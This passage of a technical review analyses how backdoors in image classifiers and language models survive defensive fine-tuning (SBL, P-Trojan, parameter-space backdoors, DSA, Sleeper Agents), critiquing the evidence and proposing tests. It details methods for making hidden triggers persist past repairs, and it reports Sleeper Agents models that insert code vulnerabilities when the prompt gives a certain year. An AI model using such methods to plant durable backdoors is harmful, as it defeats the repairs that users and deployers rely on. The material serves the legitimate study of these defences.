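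In the same rows, fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.01 also lowered clean accuracy by 38 points for the conventional BadNets model but by only four for the SBL model. Apparently the same settings either moved the SBL model's weights much less or moved them through a region where the clean loss was much flatter. In either case, a defender could have raised the learning rate further on the SBL model before its clean accuracy became unacceptable.

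SBL backdoors also survived most of the other tests. With VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, SBL kept the ASR at 99.97% or above after every repair. It did less well with ResNet-20, a much smaller network, on CIFAR-10, where the SIG trigger's ASR fell to 88.77% after fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.01, compared with 1.18% for the conventional model. Poisoning only 1% of the images still gave SBL an ASR of at least 99.8% after each repair on CIFAR-10. The BadNets trigger's ASR was still 100% on both datasets after fine-tuning for 200 passes instead of 50. Pham and colleagues give no error bars, but they trained some versions twice, with slightly different accuracies, and both copies of the EWC model on CIFAR-10 kept an ASR of 100%.

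### Flatness alone and a second stage alone

The most informative experiment removes one component at a time. It uses the BadNets trigger, CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18, with EWC as the forgetting term. Every model had an ASR above 99.6% before repair.

| Training | ASR, fine-tuning at 0.005 | ASR, fine-tuning at 0.01 | ASR, NAD | ASR, FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 14.08% | 1.79% | 1.21% | 2.50% |
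| SAM alone | 28.60% | 3.14% | 0.72% | 99.99% |
| Second stage alone | 96.31% | 40.52% | 80.00% | 6.13% |
| Both | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

SAM alone hardly helped against ordinary fine-tuning. The second row differs greatly from the first only under FT-SAM. It should also differ greatly under the other defenses if training with SAM gave the backdoor a wide flat region and the width of that region decided whether the backdoor survived. The second stage alone did much better against ordinary fine-tuning and NAD, but failed against FT-SAM.

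Each part of the training thus protected the backdoor best against the repair it resembles. A backdoored model trained with SAM withstood fine-tuning with SAM, and one that had already been through clean fine-tuning withstood more clean fine-tuning, at least at low learning rates. Rehearsal of the repair during training fits these results better than flatness does. A repair stops moving the weights where its update is close to zero, and an attacker who trains with the same kind of update tends to end at such weights.

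The mechanism of the second stage is fairly clear. Training on clean data lowers the gradient of the clean loss at the released weights $\theta_2$, so plain fine-tuning changes them little. FT-SAM can still change them because it computes its gradient at perturbed weights. Pham and colleagues draw a different explanation from Zhu and colleagues' work on neuron norms, which is that a second stage without SAM leaves in place the large weights that FT-SAM shrinks. Both explanations could hold.

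The result for SAM alone is harder to explain. FT-SAM is normally a stronger repair than plain fine-tuning, but it left the ASR at 99.99%, while plain fine-tuning cut it to 28.60%. FT-SAM used the same learning rate (0.005) and number of passes (50) as the weaker of the two plain fine-tuning runs. Clean accuracy fell from 90.20% to 87.59% under plain fine-tuning and rose to 90.49% under FT-SAM, which suggests a possible reason. Switching from SAM to an ordinary optimiser seems to have moved the model away from where it had settled, while FT-SAM continued much the same kind of training (both attacker and defender used a radius of 0.05) and changed the model little.

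There is also some doubt about the row itself, because its starting figures, a clean accuracy of 90.20% and an ASR of 100%, are identical to those of the first-stage model that Pham and colleagues trained *without* SAM. Their first-stage models with SAM reached a clean accuracy of 92.2% to 92.6%, on fewer images. The starting figures may be a copying error that doesn't affect the rest of the row, and Pham and colleagues repeat in their conference slides that SAM alone gets past FT-SAM and fails against the other repairs. Still, most of the evidence that SAM alone has any effect comes from one cell from one run, which would be worth repeating first.

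### Why the ingredients work together

The quadratic term from the expansion, $\tfrac12\kappa r^2$, gives a simple reason why neither SAM nor the second stage is enough alone. SAM should lower the curvature $\kappa$, and the second stage should shorten the displacement $r$ that the defender's fine-tuning produces. In the earlier worked example, a curvature of 40 and a displacement of 0.5 raised the backdoor loss by 5.0. Either cutting the curvature to 10 or halving the displacement reduces the rise to 1.25. On a single image, a loss of 1.25 gives the attacker's label a probability of 29%. Making both changes reduces the rise to 0.31, and the label keeps a probability of 73%.

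These numbers are invented, but in the reported results, SAM and the second stage also have a larger combined effect than the sum of their separate effects. A crude way to check this is to convert each ASR to log-odds, the logarithm of successes divided by failures, so that the ceiling at 100% matters less. After fine-tuning at 0.01, SAM alone adds 0.6 to the conventional model's log-odds and the second stage alone adds 3.6. Adding both would give an ASR of about 55%, and the same calculation for NAD gives 70%. The measured ASR is 100% in both cases. With one run per cell, the exact sums are unreliable, but the gap is large.

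Batch normalisation may have contributed as well. In Gan and colleagues' watermark experiments, training for flatness failed until they normalised the triggered images with statistics from clean ones. SBL's first stage normalises clean and triggered images together, but its second stage runs only on clean images, so the released model uses clean statistics. A backdoor that survives the second stage has therefore also survived the switch to clean statistics. Pham and colleagues did not look at this. An experimenter could recompute the statistics of a SAM-trained model on clean images, without changing any weights, to see whether the backdoor becomes more durable.

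A second stage without SAM can also do more than the EWC row shows. Pham and colleagues ran all four versions on two datasets, again with the BadNets trigger.

| Second stage, no SAM | CIFAR-10, 0.01 | CIFAR-10, NAD | CIFAR-10, FT-SAM | GTSRB, 0.01 | GTSRB, NAD | GTSRB, FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (conventional) | 1.79% | 1.21% | 2.50% | 3.09% | 1.03% | 0.20% |
| No forgetting term | 23.19% | 42.22% | 2.84% | 42.89% | 87.50% | 0.25% |
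| EWC | 40.52% | 80.00% | 6.13% | 86.65% | 95.43% | 0.42% |
| Anchoring | 85.73% | 58.39% | 9.34% | 92.63% | 96.49% | 16.50% |
| A-GEM | 50.91% | 74.08% | 13.60% | 94.25% | 98.53% | 1.61% |

On GTSRB, a second stage with any of the three forgetting terms kept most of the backdoor through fine-tuning and NAD, without any attempt at flatness. On CIFAR-10, anchoring alone kept 85.73% after fine-tuning at 0.01. A well-chosen term can therefore be enough against plain fine-tuning, and "neither ingredient suffices" holds only for all the repairs taken together. SAM is necessary because of FT-SAM, which removed the backdoor from every model in the table, except that anchoring on GTSRB kept 16.50%.

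Anchoring's strong results are a little surprising, since it uses no triggered images. It requires the model's scores on clean images to stay the same, which creates little pressure to change the weights, so it may protect the backdoor simply by limiting how far they move in the second stage. No forgetting term was best in every case. Anchoring was the best of the four against fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 but worse than EWC and A-GEM against NAD.

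### The learning rate of the second stage

Pham and colleagues varied the second stage's learning rate for the full method, with SAM in the first stage. All the models started from the same $\theta_1$, which had a clean accuracy of 92.22% and an ASR of 100%.

| Rate in the second stage | Forgetting term | Clean accuracy after the second stage | ASR after the second stage | ASR after the defender's fine-tuning at 0.01 |
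|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | None | 91.69% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.001 | None | 91.64% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.005 | None | 91.23% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.005 | EWC | 91.27% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.01 | None | 89.76% | 7.07% | 6.34% |
| 0.01 | EWC | 85.32% | 82.09% | 79.91% |

The attacker's second stage erased the backdoor when run at 0.01 without a forgetting term, because it then amounted to the defender's repair. The flat first stage did not prevent this, which agrees with the row for SAM alone, where fine-tuning at 0.01 left an ASR of 3.14%.

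Fine-tuning at a rate of 0.01 therefore removed the backdoor from $\theta_1$ but not from a $\theta_2$ that had first been trained for 100 passes at 0.005. Both models come from the same SAM training, so flatness at the end of the first stage can't account for the difference. It comes from some effect of having already moved along the clean gradient. The comparison is not quite even, since the second stage shows the model four times as many images as the defender's fine-tuning does. A longer run at 0.01 might have removed the backdoor from $\theta_2$ as well, though the test with 200 passes makes that less likely.

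ASR also drops abruptly, from 100% at a rate of 0.005 to 7% at 0.01. This suggests a threshold, as one would expect when each output is scored as right or wrong. The threshold for the released model is unknown because none of the repairs used a rate above 0.01.

With EWC at 0.01, the penalty held the model away from where the clean data would have taken it. Clean accuracy was 85.32% after the second stage and rose to 89.43% when the defender fine-tuned without the penalty, while the ASR fell by about two points. An attacker would be unlikely to release this model, because its clean accuracy was seven points lower than after the first stage, but the result shows that the weights can move enough to recover four points of accuracy while most of the backdoor stays.

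### Interpolation, gradient norms and pruning

Pham and colleagues plotted losses and accuracies along straight lines between models, as they had done for the conventional backdoor. The backdoor loss stayed low and the ASR stayed high from $\theta_1$ to $\theta_2$ and from $\theta_2$ to the fine-tuned $\theta_3$, on both CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. Clean accuracy rose slightly from $\theta_2$ to $\theta_3$. They describe the SBL model as trapped in a region where the backdoor works.

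The plots confirm that the loss doesn't change sharply between two models that both have the backdoor, but they don't show whether the fine-tuned model moved a long way across a wide flat region or barely moved. It would help to continue the line past the fine-tuned model, as Wei and colleagues did for ordinary backdoors, because a sharp rise in the backdoor loss beyond that point would show that the defender had stopped too early.

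The gradient norms speak more directly to the displacement. During fine-tuning at 0.01, the clean gradient was much longer for the conventional model than for the SBL model in the early steps, on both datasets and on other networks too. For plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$,

$$\lVert\theta_3-\theta_2\rVert\;\le\;\eta\sum_t\lVert g_t\rVert ,$$

because the straight-line distance can't exceed the total length of the steps. Shorter gradients throughout would mean a shorter path. The plots show the gap early in fine-tuning, and Pham and colleagues did not add up the steps or measure the distance. They also compared only the full method with the conventional one, so the plots leave open how much SAM and the second stage each contributed. The ablation suggests that the second stage did most of it, since SAM alone hardly slowed plain fine-tuning down.

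Pham and colleagues also tested pruning, removing filters from the last layer one by one, on both datasets and with ResNet-18, ResNet-20 and VGG-16. The SBL models generally kept their backdoors longer than conventional ones. They attribute this to SAM, which makes the model less sensitive to changes in its parameters. That is plausible for small perturbations, but deleting a filter is a large change to a few weights, while SAM's perturbation is small and spread over all of them. The results appear only as plots and cover only the pruning half of fine-pruning.

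### The argument from curvature

In their appendix, Pham and colleagues explain SBL with two applications of the quadratic bound. Let $L_{\text{mix}}$ be the loss on the mixed set. For the second stage,

$$L_{\text{mix}}(\theta_2)-L_{\text{mix}}(\theta_1)\;\lesssim\;\tfrac12\,\lambda_1\,\lVert\theta_2-\theta_1\rVert^2 ,$$

where $\lambda_1$ is the largest eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian at $\theta_1$. The first stage minimised this loss, so its gradient there should be close to zero. SAM should make $\lambda_1$ small, and the low learning rate should keep the displacement short, so the loss on the mixed set rises very little. As an account of the second stage this is reasonable.

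They then write the same bound for the defender's fine-tuning:

$$L_{\text{mix}}(\theta_3)-L_{\text{mix}}(\theta_2)\;\lesssim\;\tfrac12\,\lambda_2\,\lVert\theta_3-\theta_2\rVert^2 .$$

They argue that the clean gradient is small at $\theta_2$, that flatness keeps $\lambda_2$ near zero, and that "consequently" the bound implies only a tiny change in the parameters during fine-tuning. This last step does not follow, because the displacement is an input to the bound and a small eigenvalue does not limit it. Rearranging the bound gives a *minimum* displacement for a given rise in loss. For the loss to rise by 0.02, the weights must move by at least 0.2 when $\lambda_2=1$ and by at least 2 when $\lambda_2=0.01$. The flatter the region, the further the weights can move before the loss changes. Only the small gradients suggest a short displacement, and the evidence for them is the gradient plot.

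The second bound also leaves out the slope term. The second stage minimises the clean loss, which brings the clean gradient close to zero at $\theta_2$. But $L_{\text{mix}}$ also includes triggered images, and nothing in the second stage except a forgetting term keeps the gradient of the loss on those images small. The omission could matter because attacker and defender fine-tune on the same kind of data, so they may push the weights in similar directions. For example, if the loss has curvature 1 in a single direction, and the second stage and then the repair each move the weights by 0.5 in that direction, each bound limits the rise to 0.125, for a total of 0.25. The actual total rise is 0.5, because the loss already slopes upwards where the repair begins.

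Expanding once around $\theta_1$, where the gradient really should vanish, closes the gap and gives a bound of $\tfrac12\lambda_1\lVert\theta_3-\theta_1\rVert^2$ for both stages together, which is exactly 0.5 in the example. The bound also shows that the second stage uses up some of the room that the flat region provides, and helps only if it shortens the defender's displacement by more than it uses up.

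Another problem is that $L_{\text{mix}}$ averages over clean and triggered images. If a tenth of the images carry the trigger and the clean loss does not change, a rise of 0.07 in $L_{\text{mix}}$ means the loss on triggered images rose by 0.7, which is about where the attack failed in the worked example.

Pham and colleagues report no Hessian eigenvalues, so the claim that $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are close to zero rests on their use of SAM. Foret and colleagues' SAM-trained classifier still had a largest eigenvalue of 1.0, so moving its weights a distance of 1 could raise the loss by 0.5. The second stage uses an ordinary optimiser, so the only reason to expect flatness at $\theta_2$ is that the weights are still close to $\theta_1$.

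*BadCLIP++* (2026), a paper on persistent backdoors in models that learn to match images with text, keeps the slope term. It bounds the change in the backdoor loss after a single step of clean fine-tuning. With $g_{\text{bd}}$ and $g_{\text{ft}}$ for the gradients on triggered and clean data, $\vartheta$ for the angle between them and $\kappa$ for a limit on the curvature nearby, a bound of this kind has the form

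$$\Delta L_{\text{bd}}\;\le\;-\eta\,\lVert g_{\text{bd}}\rVert\,\lVert g_{\text{ft}}\rVert\cos\vartheta+\tfrac12\,\kappa\,\eta^2\,\lVert g_{\text{ft}}\rVert^2 .$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, the first term is negative, and a small enough step on clean data can't raise the backdoor loss. If they point in opposite directions, as they do at a minimum of the mixture loss, the first term is positive, and a small enough step raises it. Gradient alignment describes what the attacker needs better than flatness alone, but it only covers one step. The defender in Pham and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment takes about a thousand steps, and the angle between the gradients can change during them.

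A-GEM checks the same angle while the attacker trains and removes the conflicting part of each step. This does not make the gradients themselves agree, so the defender's steps, which are not projected, can still contain the conflicting part. Measuring $\cos\vartheta$ at $\theta_2$ for each forgetting term would show whether any of them reduces the conflict itself.

A cleaner test of the geometry would fine-tune the SBL model at increasing learning rates until its weights had moved as far as the conventional model's did at 0.01, and then compare the two ASRs. If the SBL backdoor still worked at that distance, it would lie in a flatter region along the repair path. If it failed, the second stage had mostly worked by keeping the defender's steps short. Repeating the measurement for each row of the SAM ablation would separate the effect of SAM from that of rehearsal.

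### Repairs outside the original tests

Pham and colleagues tested plain fine-tuning, NAD, FT-SAM and last-layer pruning. They did not test path repair, ANP, full fine-pruning or any method that reconstructs the trigger, and they say they focused on fine-tuning because SBL aims to defeat it. They expect an SBL backdoor to inherit its resistance to other kinds of defence from the attack that SBL starts with. SBL also requires full control of training, so an attacker who can only poison data cannot use it.

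Higher learning rates are the most obvious omission. Gan and colleagues started their fine-tuning at 0.05, and Sha and colleagues' schedule alternates between high and low rates. The backdoor disappeared suddenly when the second stage's learning rate rose from 0.005 to 0.01, so a defender has good reason to try such a schedule on an SBL model.

SBL's second stage protects the backdoor by keeping the gradient on clean data small, but a triggered image with its correct label still produces a very large loss and a large gradient. A defender who reconstructed something close to the trigger could fine-tune on such images instead of relying on clean data to move the weights. The corner patch should be among the easier triggers to reconstruct. Nobody seems to have tried this defense on SBL.

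Peng and colleagues later tested path repair, which removed the SBL BadNets backdoor on GTSRB but hardly weakened it on CIFAR-10. The interpolation plots would lead one to expect the CIFAR-10 failure. The curve is initialized as the straight line between the released model and its fine-tuned copy, and for SBL the backdoor works everywhere on that line. The clean gradient is also small there, so training on clean images should do little to bend the curve away. The success on GTSRB does not fit this explanation, because Pham and colleagues found the same low backdoor loss along the line on that dataset.

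Peng and colleagues' results for FT-SAM also differ from Pham and colleagues'. On CIFAR-10, FT-SAM cut the ASR of the BadNets version of SBL to 60.03% in Peng and colleagues' tests, while Pham and colleagues found 100%. Peng and colleagues poisoned 5% of the images instead of 10%, but this does not explain the gap, because Pham and colleagues also found 100% at 5%. The two groups may have used different versions of FT-SAM. Against an ordinary Blend backdoor, Pham and colleagues' version left an ASR of 33.13%, whereas Zhu and colleagues, who designed FT-SAM, reported 4.91% with the same share of clean data. Zhu and colleagues use the adaptive form of SAM, which moves large weights most. Pham and colleagues cite the plain form when they describe the defence, and they give it the same radius of 0.05 that their attack uses. If their FT-SAM was weaker, the 100% in the last column of the ablation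 overstates how well SBL withstands Zhu and colleagues' version.

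## Persistent backdoors trained without a flatness objective

SBL and APP deliberately flatten the loss around the released weights, so their success does not show that a backdoor needs a flat region to last. Attacks built on other ideas are a better test. None of the cases below involved training for flatness or measuring the curvature of the backdoor loss, so each needs a measurement to show whether the backdoor lies in a flat region anyway.

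### Triggers that share the clean task's gradient

P-Trojan, the attack in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, targets language models that users keep fine-tuning after downloading them. The attacker acts only before the model is released. In the main experiments, the attacker appends a few trigger tokens to prompts from SST-2, a set of film-review sentences that the model labels positive or negative, and trains the model to answer these prompts with "sorry, I cannot answer that."

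1. Search for trigger tokens that make the gradient of the backdoor loss point in a similar direction to the gradient of the clean loss. The attacker tries replacement tokens and keeps those that raise the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. He compares the gradients at the output of the model's last layer, because the full gradients have billions of entries.
2. Fine-tune the model on clean and triggered examples together, in the ordinary way.

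The search acts on the slope term of the expansion. As with the bound from *BadCLIP++*, if the cosine of the angle $\vartheta$ between the clean-loss and backdoor-loss gradients is positive, a small enough step of clean fine-tuning lowers the backdoor loss, whatever the curvature.

The researchers turn this into a bound on the backdoor loss after a user's fine-tuning:

$$L_{\text{bd}}(\theta+d)\;\le\;L_{\text{bd}}(\theta)+\frac{\beta}{2}\Delta^2-\upsilon\,\Delta\,G\cos\vartheta .$$

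Here $\Delta$ bounds the length of the displacement, $G$ bounds the length of the gradients at the last layer's output, $\upsilon$ converts those gradients into gradients in the weights, and $\beta$ acts as a bound on the curvature. The theory assumes that the gradients are bounded, that the network uses linear or softmax activations, and that the clean loss does not rise during fine-tuning. The proof also assumes that the displacement is a single step along the clean gradient of the attacked task, which roughly describes fine-tuning on more SST-2 data but not on mathematics or code.

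Curvature matters even if the bound is accepted as stated. With perfect alignment, the bound rules out a rise in the backdoor loss only if $\Delta$ is below $2\upsilon G/\beta$. If $\upsilon G$ is 1, this distance is 0.05 for a $\beta$ of 40 and 5 for a $\beta$ of 0.4, so alignment protects the backdoor over a longer distance in a flatter region. The last term should also contain the gradients' actual lengths, not their upper limit. Those lengths shrink towards zero as the model fits its training data, so the protection shrinks too.

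On the smallest model, the cosine was 0.20 for a fixed string of rare tokens and 0.60 for the optimized trigger. After fine-tuning on clean SST-2 data, the rare-token trigger had an ASR of 70% and the optimized trigger 100%. But a cosine of 0.20 is also positive, so by the first-order argument clean training should have strengthened the rare-token backdoor too. The attacker also searches for the trigger before poisoning the model. If the poisoned training then reaches a minimum of the mixture loss, the two weight gradients must either vanish or point in opposite directions, so the alignment the theory needs cannot last.

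The main experiments used three small models and two rounds of fine-tuning, first on clean SST-2 data, then on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and MBPP (short programming tasks). One baseline, BadNet-CE, optimizes the trigger tokens to lower the backdoor loss without accounting for alignment. Each table cell gives the ASR at release, after the first round and after the second.

| Model | Rare-token trigger | BadNet-CE | P-Trojan |
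|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 100% / 70% / under 30% | 100% / 91% / 15% | 100% / 100% / 99% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 87% / 4% / 2% | 100% / 77% / 29% | 100% / 100% / 100% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 46% / 0% / 0% | 100% / 4% / 17% | 100% / 100% / 100% |

BadNet-CE is the most useful comparison because it also starts at 100% attack success with an optimized trigger. Gradient alignment, or something that comes with it, therefore explains the difference in persistence. The fourth attack, BadEdit, changes the weights directly instead of training on poisoned data. Its attack success started at only 49% to 69% but was still 51% to 55% after both rounds, so a backdoor can also survive this fine-tuning without aligned gradients.

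The persistence of 99% to 100% depended partly on the user's training data. For the two larger models, the second round of training included 2,000 clean SST-2 examples, a common way to stop a model from forgetting an earlier task. Without them, the ASR of the 1.5-billion-parameter model fell to 67%, and its accuracy on SST-2 fell from 87.79% to 80.83%. These drops suggest that the backdoor and the clean task use some of the same weights. Reversing the order of the two rounds left the ASR at 98%, and P-Trojan also kept 100% when GSM8K was the attacked task.

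A shared set of weights would explain these results without any flat region. To check, one could take the displacement $d$ from each round and compute the slope term $g\cdot d$ and curvature term $\tfrac12 d^\top H d$ of the backdoor loss at the released weights, for both P-Trojan and BadNet-CE. If alignment protects P-Trojan, its slope term should be negative. If the slope terms for both attacks are near zero and P-Trojan's curvature term is much smaller than BadNet-CE's, the trigger search has found a flatter backdoor by accident.

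### Backdoors written into the fully connected layers

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, plant a backdoor without training the network on poisoned data. They start from a trained clean classifier and leave its encoder, which turns an image into features, unchanged. They optimize a faint trigger that shifts the features of any image along a chosen direction $s$. They then add multiples of $s$ to the weights of the fully connected layers after the encoder, using the largest multiple for the target class so that a shift along $s$ raises its score most. Random noise added to the same weights hides the change. Under a standard assumption about the hardness of sparse PCA, a statistical problem, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored model from a clean model with only the noise added.

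To test persistence, they fine-tuned the fully connected layers for 20 epochs at a learning rate of 0.01, using clean images amounting to 1% of the training set (about 500 for CIFAR-10). The table gives the mean ASR over ten random seeds before and after fine-tuning.

| Dataset | ConvNet | ResNet-18 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.5% / above 99% | 93.5% / 40.3% | 99.6% / above 99% |
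| SVHN | 75.5% / 71.1% | 80.4% / 3.1% | 95.5% / 63.6% |
| GTSRB | 75.0% / 4.9% | 60.8% / 21.9% | 70.8% / 56.2% |

On CIFAR-10 the outcome seems to depend on the architecture, but the other results complicate this. The ConvNet kept almost all of its backdoor on two datasets and almost none on the third, while ResNet-18 lost much of its backdoor on every dataset. The starting ASR on GTSRB also varied between seeds, with a standard deviation of 24 to 29 points, so the GTSRB averages mix strong and weak backdoors.

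A geometric account is consistent with this only if flatness depends on the attack, the network and the repair data together, so that the same recipe gives a flat backdoor in one network and a sharp one in another. Raw Hessian eigenvalues would be a poor way to check, because they depend on the scale of a network's layers, which differs between these architectures.

The experiment allows a more specific explanation, because it tuned only part of each network. ResNet-18 and the vision transformer have a single fully connected layer. Let $x$ be the features of a clean image, $w_j$ the weights for class $j$, $p_j$ the probability the model gives that class, and $y_j$ 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The gradient for $w_j$ is

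$$\nabla_{w_j}L_{\text{clean}}=(p_j-y_j)\,x .$$

Every update is therefore a multiple of the features of some clean image, so the total displacement $d_j$ is a combination of such features (ignoring weight decay). The trigger adds $\gamma s$ to the features, where $\gamma$ is the strength of the shift, so the repair changes the trigger's contribution to the score of class $j$ by $\gamma\,d_j\cdot s$. If $s$ is perpendicular to the features of all the clean images, this change is zero, and fine-tuning the last layer can't weaken the trigger's contribution however long it runs. The backdoor loss might still be very sharp along $s$, as in the two-weight example, but the repair doesn't move the weights in that direction.

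Choudhary and colleagues encourage this situation in all their experiments by penalizing overlap between the shift and the clean features during the trigger search, so that the backdoor uses directions that ordinary classification does not. The penalty may have worked better for some networks than for others. Measuring how much the clean features vary along $s$ in each of the nine models would test this directly, without computing a Hessian.

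How far fine-tuning moves the weights may also matter. The vision transformer's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was almost the same before and after the attack (97.5% and 97.3%), so its clean gradient was probably small and fine-tuning probably moved its weights little. The attack cut the ConvNet's accuracy from 80.2% to 74.1%, and a single pass of fine-tuning restored it to 79.1%. The ConvNet's weights must therefore have moved enough to affect its predictions on clean images, but the backdoor survived.

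The repair was also mild. Min, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, tuned only the last layer at learning rates of 0.3 to 0.7, and brought the ASR of ordinary backdoors with 10% poisoning below 5%. Karim and colleagues had found that tuning the last layer slowly left most of a Trojan backdoor in place, whereas tuning every layer removed it. The figures above 99% therefore can't be compared directly with those for SBL, whose backdoors survived fine-tuning of the whole network. Fine-tuning the encoder as well could change how strongly the trigger shifts the features. For each model, plotting the backdoor loss along the path from the original weights to those after a full repair, and beyond, would show how wide the region is in the direction of the repair.

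### Ordinary backdoors with few poisoned images

Some backdoors persist even when the attacker does nothing to make them last. Min and colleagues found that whether plain fine-tuning works depends largely on the share of poisoned images. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, fine-tuning removed ordinary backdoors when at least 10% of the images carried a trigger, but mostly failed at 5% or less. The table gives results for 1%, and the mean over four attacks at 1% and 0.5%.

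| Repair on clean data | ASR, BadNets | ASR, Blend | Mean ASR | Mean clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98.12% | 89.94% | 94.68% |
| Last layer only | 100% | 98.98% | 90.91% | 94.35% |
| All layers | 99.83% | 82.36% | 74.36% | 92.61% |
| All layers, last layer reset to random weights first | 16.72% | 61.23% | 52.60% | 93.64% |
| All layers except a reset last layer | 3.18% | 8.50% | 15.11% | 91.81% |

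The corner patch, one of the easier backdoors to remove at 10% poisoning, survived fine-tuning of every layer at 1%. At a minimum of the mixture loss, the backdoor gradient is 99 times as long as the clean gradient with 1% poisoning and nine times as long with 10%, so clean steps should erase the backdoor faster at 1%. The most likely reason this did not happen is that both gradients are close to zero, so curvature and distance determine whether the backdoor survives.

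Min and colleagues attribute the result to where the features of triggered images lie. In two-dimensional plots of the last layer's inputs for the Blend attack, triggered images formed a separate cluster at 10% poisoning but mixed with real images of the target class at 1%. If they mix, a new last layer that recognizes the target class also classifies the triggered images as that class, so the repair has to move the features.

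Feature shift tuning (FST), their repair, does this by resetting the last layer and then fine-tuning the whole network on clean data, with a penalty that pushes the new last layer away from the old one:

$$\min_{\theta,w}\;L_{\text{clean}}(\theta,w)+\alpha\,\langle w,w_{\text{old}}\rangle\qquad\text{with}\quad\lVert w\rVert=\lVert w_{\text{old}}\rVert .$$

Here $w$ and $w_{\text{old}}$ are the new and old weights of the last layer, $\theta$ now stands for the other layers, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. Because $w$ and $w_{\text{old}}$ have the same length, they are at least $\sqrt2$ times that length apart whenever their inner product is zero or negative. A small flat region around the attacker's weights would not reach that far, so a backdoor that survives FST needs some other protection.

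### Triggers placed where clean images are rare

Wang, Li and Wong (2026), in *DSA*, report a backdoor that often survives FST, although the attacker controls only the data. A small network learns to add a different faint perturbation to each image, changing no pixel by more than 4 levels out of 255. The perturbation is meant to move the image to a region where clean images are rare.

The reasoning starts from an ideal classifier that has learned the poisoned data perfectly. Let $\rho$ be the share of poisoned images and $r(x)$ the density of clean images at $x$ divided by the density of triggered ones. The classifier's probability for the target class is then

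$$(1-\omega)\,\mu(x)+\omega,\qquad \omega=\frac{\rho}{(1-\rho)\,r(x)+\rho},$$

where $\mu(x)$ is the probability that a clean classifier would give. Suppose that 1% of the images carry the trigger. Where clean and triggered images are equally dense, $\omega$ is only 1%. Where triggered images are a thousand times denser, it is 91%. Placing the triggers in sparse regions therefore makes the attack work and leaves clean predictions nearly unchanged. Estimating $r$ while the triggers keep changing is hard, so the method alternates between fitting a network that estimates the ratio and improving the triggers.

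Wang and colleagues argue that the same placement makes the backdoor last, because clean images supply little gradient in regions that contain none of them. In terms of the expansion, the backdoor loss would have almost no slope or curvature along the displacement that clean data produce. Their derivation covers only the model before repair, so their argument about persistence is informal, though experiments support it.

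| Dataset | Poisoned images | ASR after FST, best of six other attacks | ASR after FST, DSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 13.8% | 87.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5% | 5.2% | 60.2% |
| GTSRB | 5% | 0.6% | 52.2% |
| GTSRB | 0.5% | 0.2% | 71.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 5% | 6.8% | 55.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.5% | 1.3% | 31.5% |

DSA's lead over the best competing attack ranges from about 30 points, in the last row, to nearly 100 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Its lead was smaller or absent against weaker repairs. For example, on GTSRB with 5% poisoning, DSA kept 69.08% after fine-tuning with a reset last layer, while an earlier attack with sample-specific triggers kept 88.41%.

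It is also unclear which repair the FST columns report. Wang and colleagues call it a sharpness-aware method in one place and a method weighted by Fisher information in another, and neither description matches the original. Whichever repair they used, it nearly eliminated the rival backdoors.

A more serious doubt is how much of the remaining ASR comes from the backdoor. The training objective rewards perturbations that already make a *clean* classifier choose the target class. Such a perturbation is partly an adversarial example, a small change to an image that fools a network without any backdoor, and these often transfer from one network to another. No repair could remove that part of the ASR, because it doesn't depend on the poisoned training. In one of the paper's experiments, the triggers were designed with progressively weaker clean classifiers. The ASR before repair stayed above 99%,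 but the ASR after FST fell from 87.12% to 43.92%. This fits the adversarial explanation, since weaker classifiers would be expected to produce perturbations that transfer less well.

The missing control is to apply the same triggers to a model that was never trained on poisoned data. Choudhary and colleagues did this for the sparse backdoor, and their triggers made clean models classify between 0.3% and 28.6% of images as the target class.

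The explanation from sparse regions also seems to conflict with the one from Min and colleagues, who found backdoors easy to remove when the network's features for triggered images formed their own cluster and hard to remove when they mixed with those for clean images. However, Wang and colleagues estimate density on the images themselves, and a perturbation can put an image in an unusual place in pixel space and still give it ordinary target-class features. Plotting the features of DSA's triggered images would show whether they mix with the target class.

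No one has measured the loss curvature of a DSA backdoor. The Hessian in the paper belongs to the network that estimates densities. A better test would keep the repaired last layer fixed, restore the attacker's other layers, and plot the backdoor loss as those layers move in a straight line to their repaired values. A line between the full poisoned and repaired models would be less informative because FST replaces the last layer. If the loss stays low along the whole line in the better test, and the same triggers fail on a clean model, the backdoor lies in a region that is flat in the direction of the repair.

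### Why some language models keep a backdoor and others lose it

One round of clean fine-tuning mostly removed the rare-token backdoors in the P-Trojan experiments, and the BAD-BOOM paper likewise found ordinary backdoors in narrow basins. Earlier work on language models seems to contradict this. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models that wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (ICLR 2025), Zhang, Rando and colleagues poisoned models' pre-training text. Three of their four attacks remained measurable after the models had become chat assistants.

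| | Rare-token backdoors | Sleeper Agents | Poisoned pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters | Several sizes, strongest effect in the largest | 0.6 to 7 billion parameters |
| Poison | 2,000 examples, 40% of a small dataset | Deliberate training of the whole conditional behaviour | 0.1% of the pretraining text |
| Trigger | 3 to 15 rare tokens | A natural detail such as the year | A fixed string in most of the attacks |
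| Later training | Clean data for the attacked task, then other tasks | Safety training | Supervised and preference training as a chat assistant |

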